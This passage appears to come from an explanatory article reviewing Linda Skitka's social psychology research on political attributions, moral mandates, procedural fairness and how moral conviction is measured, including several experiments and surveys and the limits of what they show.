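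Skitka and Tetlock also tested whether liberals help everyone because it saves them from thinking. They had 132 students choose among applicants for AZT and for job training, and made half of them first answer 13 questions about every applicant. Answering the questions did not make students more or less generous. Across both groups, 77% of liberals gave AZT to all 16 patients, while 61% of conservatives refused it to at least one. The selection sheet also listed a "Person Q", whom the researchers had not described. Many students gave Person Q the drug, but liberals were no more likely to do so than conservatives.

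The table shows how many of four applicants the students helped, on average.

| Type of applicant | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS patients who took sexual risks after learning how the disease spreads | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.26 |
| AIDS patients infected by a blood transfusion | 3.70 | 3.76 | 4.00 |
| Unemployed people who lost a job through poor effort | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.95 |
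| Unemployed people who lost a job in a poor economy | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.93 |

Liberals were less forgiving about jobs than about AIDS. Conservatives also gave AZT to fewer gay patients than straight ones, an average of 5.45 out of eight compared with 6.91, while liberals made no such distinction. The gay and straight patients had caught the disease in the same ways, so blame for risky behavior can't fully explain the conservatives' choices.

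Skitka and Tetlock concluded from all three studies that liberals try to avoid putting a price on lives, and that conservatives want to punish people who break social norms and to deter free riders.

The broader pattern, called the "ideo-attribution effect", is that liberals tend to explain social problems by people's circumstances, and conservatives by the people themselves. Women Also Know Stuff lists this effect and moral conviction as the research Skitka is probably best known for. In 2002 Skitka, Elizabeth Mullen and three colleagues compared three explanations for it. Liberals and conservatives might have different habits of mind, which would affect how they explain anything. They might be repeating scripts learned from their political side. Or, in what the team called "motivated correction", everyone might start by blaming the person, and liberals might then correct that first impression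 because it conflicts with their values.

The team tested for general habits of mind with two standard tasks that had no political content. In one, people judge how knowledgeable two quiz players are, although one of them wrote the questions. In the other, they guess a writer's real opinion from an essay. Liberals were as likely as conservatives to overlook the circumstances. The evidence for motivated correction came from distracting people with another task while they judged who deserved help. Correction takes effort, so distraction should interfere with it, and distracted liberals did respond more like conservatives. In a later chapter on these studies, Skitka and Washburn warn political psychologists against assuming that the minds of people on the left and right are wired differently.

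### Moral mandates

Both lines of work suggested that people's values shape their judgments of what is fair. The leading theories of fairness in the 1990s instead emphasized procedural fairness, which is how fair the process of reaching a decision seems, as distinct from the outcome. Tom Tyler, Allan Lind and others had found that people will usually accept a decision that goes against them if they think the authorities reached it fairly, for example by hearing both sides and treating everyone with respect. Psychologists call this the fair process effect.

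Skitka won a grant in 1997 to study what happens when fair procedures and fair outcomes conflict. The grant's title refers to "value pluralism", the name of Tetlock's theory of how people handle conflicts between their own values. By 2000 she was writing about "moral mandates", strong attitudes rooted in moral conviction. She predicted that people with a moral mandate would judge a procedure by whether it produced the right outcome.

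Skitka and Houston (2001) tested this in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, using invented newspaper reports of a murder case. In the first experiment, 136 students read one of 12 versions. Some learned that the defendant had bragged about the killings, some that another man had, and some that people close to the case disagreed. In versions with a proper procedure, a detective was honest with a magistrate about a doubtful tip, and the trial judge later threw out the evidence it led to. In versions with an improper procedure, the detective lied and the evidence reached the jury. Each version ended in either conviction or acquittal.

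Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41% of the variation in how fair students thought the outcome was. The detective's conduct made a difference only when guilt was unclear, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Students also thought less of the investigation and trial when a guilty man went free or an innocent one was convicted.

In the second experiment, with 123 students, either the state executed the defendant after a proper trial or a victim's father shot him dead on the way into court. Students who knew he was guilty thought his death about equally fair in both cases, and those who knew he was innocent thought it about equally unfair. Only students unsure of his guilt rated the execution as significantly fairer than the shooting (0.35 versus -1.29 on a scale from -4 to +4).

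Skitka and Houston called it disturbing that moral mandates "appear to legitimize any procedure" that achieves the right end, but their own results are less stark. They had predicted that students who knew the truth about the defendant would consider the trial and the shooting equally fair as procedures. Students instead rated the trial as fairer, and the difference did not depend on what they knew. The students could still tell a fair procedure from an unfair one, but the procedure's fairness hardly affected their view of the outcome.

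The students also had information the court lacked. Anyone who knows a man is innocent has good reason to call his execution unfair, however careful the trial, even without an unusually strong moral conviction. A better test would use a real dispute with no agreed right answer.

Skitka and Mullen studied the case of Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose mother drowned while trying to reach Florida with him. His relatives in Miami fought to keep him, but his father wanted him back in Cuba. Federal agents seized the boy in a predawn raid, and he returned to Cuba with his father weeks later. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a random national sample several weeks before the raid, just after it, and on the day he left.

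The strength of people's moral mandates about the case best predicted how fair they later considered the procedure and the outcome, and whether they accepted the decision. Skitka and Houston report that adding people's pre-raid judgments of how fairly the government was acting did not significantly improve the prediction.

In a study of abortion, civil rights and immigration, Skitka (2002) found no link between having a moral mandate and thinking political institutions unfair, as long as the institutions did not threaten the person's position. This suggests that people with moral mandates did not simply distrust the government from the start.

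### Napier and Tyler's objection

In 2008 Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler reexamined Skitka's evidence and argued that procedural fairness mattered even to people with strong moral convictions. Among them, those who considered the procedure fair were more willing to accept the decision.

The dispute depends largely on when researchers ask about the procedure. In their reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) argued that people's views of the procedure before a decision have little or no effect on whether they later accept the decision. Views given after the decision do correlate with acceptance, but the outcome may have influenced them. The murder-trial experiment supports Skitka and Mullen on this point, because changing only the verdict changed how fair the procedure seemed.

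They also conceded that people's views of the procedure before a decision sometimes predict their views of it afterwards, even among those with a moral stake in the outcome. So a reputation for fairness may have some value, although it seems to matter less than Tyler's theory would suggest. In the reply's title, moral convictions "often" override procedural fairness, which is a more defensible claim than the 2001 title's "of no consequence".

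### Defining and measuring moral conviction

Skitka later wrote less about moral mandates and more about moral conviction, the sense that a position rests on one's core beliefs about right and wrong. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue that moral conviction varies in degree and depends on how a person views an issue, not on the issue itself. For example, one person may oppose abortion because they think it is morally wrong, another because their church opposes it, and a third may support access to it simply as a backup to contraception.

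Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". Recent surveys add two more questions, about how far those feelings rest on moral principles and on basic ideas about right and wrong. People answer each question on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The 2005 studies used only the first question.

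This approach avoids the common mistake of assuming which issues people see as moral. Political scientists once concluded that moral issues had mattered less than the Iraq war in the 2004 US presidential election. They had assumed that abortion and gay marriage were moral issues and the war was not, without asking voters whether they saw the war in moral terms. However, the method relies on people understanding their own views, and two people who give the same answer may mean different things by "moral".

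In 2001, Skitka and Houston admitted that they still needed to show that moral mandates were more than strong attitudes. Psychologists measure the strength of an attitude by how extreme, important and certain it is. In 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis measured moral conviction and attitude strength separately to see whether conviction predicted anything that strength did not.

People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, both in close relationships, such as with a friend, and in distant ones, such as with the owner of a local shop. In a laboratory study, they also sat farther away from someone they believed held the opposite view. When the researchers put people who disagreed into groups and asked them to agree on a procedure for settling the issue, groups discussing a moralized issue were less cooperative and had more trouble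 agreeing on a procedure. Skitka and colleagues add that measures of attitude strength sometimes have the opposite relationship with such outcomes, which would be odd if attitude strength and moral conviction were the same thing.

There is also some physical evidence, which does not depend only on what people say about themselves. In *Fired Up by Morality*, Garrett (2018) measured people's arousal in a laboratory experiment and asked about their convictions. Stronger moral conviction went with greater skin conductance, a sign of arousal, even after accounting for how important and extreme the attitude was.

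Moral conviction also differs from religious conviction, though the two often overlap. In *Moral and religious convictions*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2018) combined 19 studies covering 12,284 people and 30 issues. They found only weak support for the idea that the two are closely tied among more religious people and separate among others. The results best fit the view that they are distinct kinds of conviction.

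### The Supreme Court and assisted suicide

The distinction between moral conviction and religion mattered in Skitka's study of *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the 2006 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to allow physician-assisted suicide. Skitka, Bauman and Brad Lytle asked people about the issue and the Court before the ruling and asked for their reactions after it.

People's moral conviction about assisted suicide, not how legitimate they had considered the Court, best predicted whether they thought the ruling was fair and accepted it. Opponents with strong moral convictions thought the decision was unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions thought it was fair and binding. This was true even of people who had initially thought highly of the Court, and regardless of how much they saw the issue in religious terms. Skitka and colleagues report that a later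 study found the same pattern after the Court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage.

Saying a ruling isn't binding is easier than breaking a law, so Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler looked for an effect on behavior. They showed people legal decisions that agreed or conflicted with the participants' moral convictions, then handed out a questionnaire with a pen and asked for both back. People were more likely to steal the pen after reading a decision that violated their convictions. The theft was minor, but participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating their disapproval this way.

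### Morality in everyday life

Court rulings and abortion are a small part of most people's moral experience. For *Morality in everyday life*, published in *Science* in 2014, Wilhelm Hofmann, Daniel Wisneski, Mark Brandt and Skitka contacted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They reported at least one on about 29% of occasions.

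Religious and nonreligious people did not differ in how often they reported doing good or bad things. Liberals and conservatives emphasized somewhat different kinds of moral concern. Being the target of a moral or immoral act had the strongest link with happiness, while doing one had the strongest link with a sense of purpose. People who had benefited from a good deed were more likely to do one later, but people who had done a good deed were somewhat more likely to do something bad afterward.

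Asking about the past hour reduces memory errors, but people can still leave out things they are ashamed of. The study is therefore better evidence about which moral events people notice and are willing to report than about who behaves well.

### The theory in its later form

By 2021 Skitka and colleagues had placed moral conviction within what they call a domain theory of attitudes. People hold some attitudes as preferences, such as a taste in music, and are happy for others to differ. They see other attitudes as conventions, such as driving on the right, which depend on a group or an authority and don't apply everywhere. People experience their moral convictions as facts that hold everywhere, whatever the authorities say, and they feel obliged to act on them.

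Several of these predictions have good support. Across 21 issues, moral conviction correlated .50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and .44 with seeing it as universal. These correlations are large for this kind of research but leave most of the variation unexplained. In another analysis, which covered more than 39,000 responses about 40 issues, people with stronger convictions were more likely to vote or take part in activism, and this was equally true on the left and right.

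The evidence that moral convictions resist persuasion is more mixed. People tend to dismiss practical arguments against their convictions, but moral arguments for the other side can sometimes change their minds. There are also hints that convictions weaken when they conflict with people's financial interests.

The theory differs from moral foundations theory, which starts with a list of values and holds that liberals care most about harm and fairness, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. In *Values in Context* (2024), Teas, Hanson and colleagues ran five studies with 3,327 people to test whether the link between considering a value relevant and holding a moral conviction depends on a person's politics. The article's subtitle refers to "(dis)connections" between the two, which suggests only a partial match. If so, knowing which values someone endorses isn't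 enough to tell whether they see a particular issue as moral.

A 2025 review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, largely accepts Skitka's description. It also cites evidence that people see a moral belief as more objective when they think others agree with it, which complicates her claim that moral convictions are independent of peers. Other people's opinions may affect how much someone's position feels like a fact without changing which side they take.

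### What surveys can show about cause

Most studies of moral conviction measure convictions that people already have. A survey taken before and after a ruling, like the one on assisted suicide, has an advantage over a single survey because the convictions people reported beforehand can't be a reaction to the ruling. But it can't show that moral conviction caused their response, because people with strong convictions may also know more about the issue or belong to groups that campaign on it. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as attitude strength.

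Moral conviction and emotion can also influence each other. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, people who saw their choice of candidate in moral terms later became more enthusiastic about that candidate and more hostile to the opponent. Strong emotions also predicted later increases in moral conviction.

Researchers have strengthened moral conviction in experiments, at least briefly. Wisneski and Skitka showed people pictures of aborted fetuses, other unpleasant pictures or pictures of office furniture, and flashed some of the pictures too quickly to recognize. Only the abortion pictures strengthened moral convictions about abortion, and only when people could recognize them. Disgust explained the change better than anger or thoughts of harm did.

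That experiment identifies one cause of moral conviction but does not test its effects. In the pen study, Mullen and Nadler varied the legal decision, not how strongly people moralized the issue. A more direct test of Skitka's theory would strengthen some people's moral convictions, without otherwise strengthening their opinions, and then see whether they were less willing to accept an unwelcome decision reached fairly.
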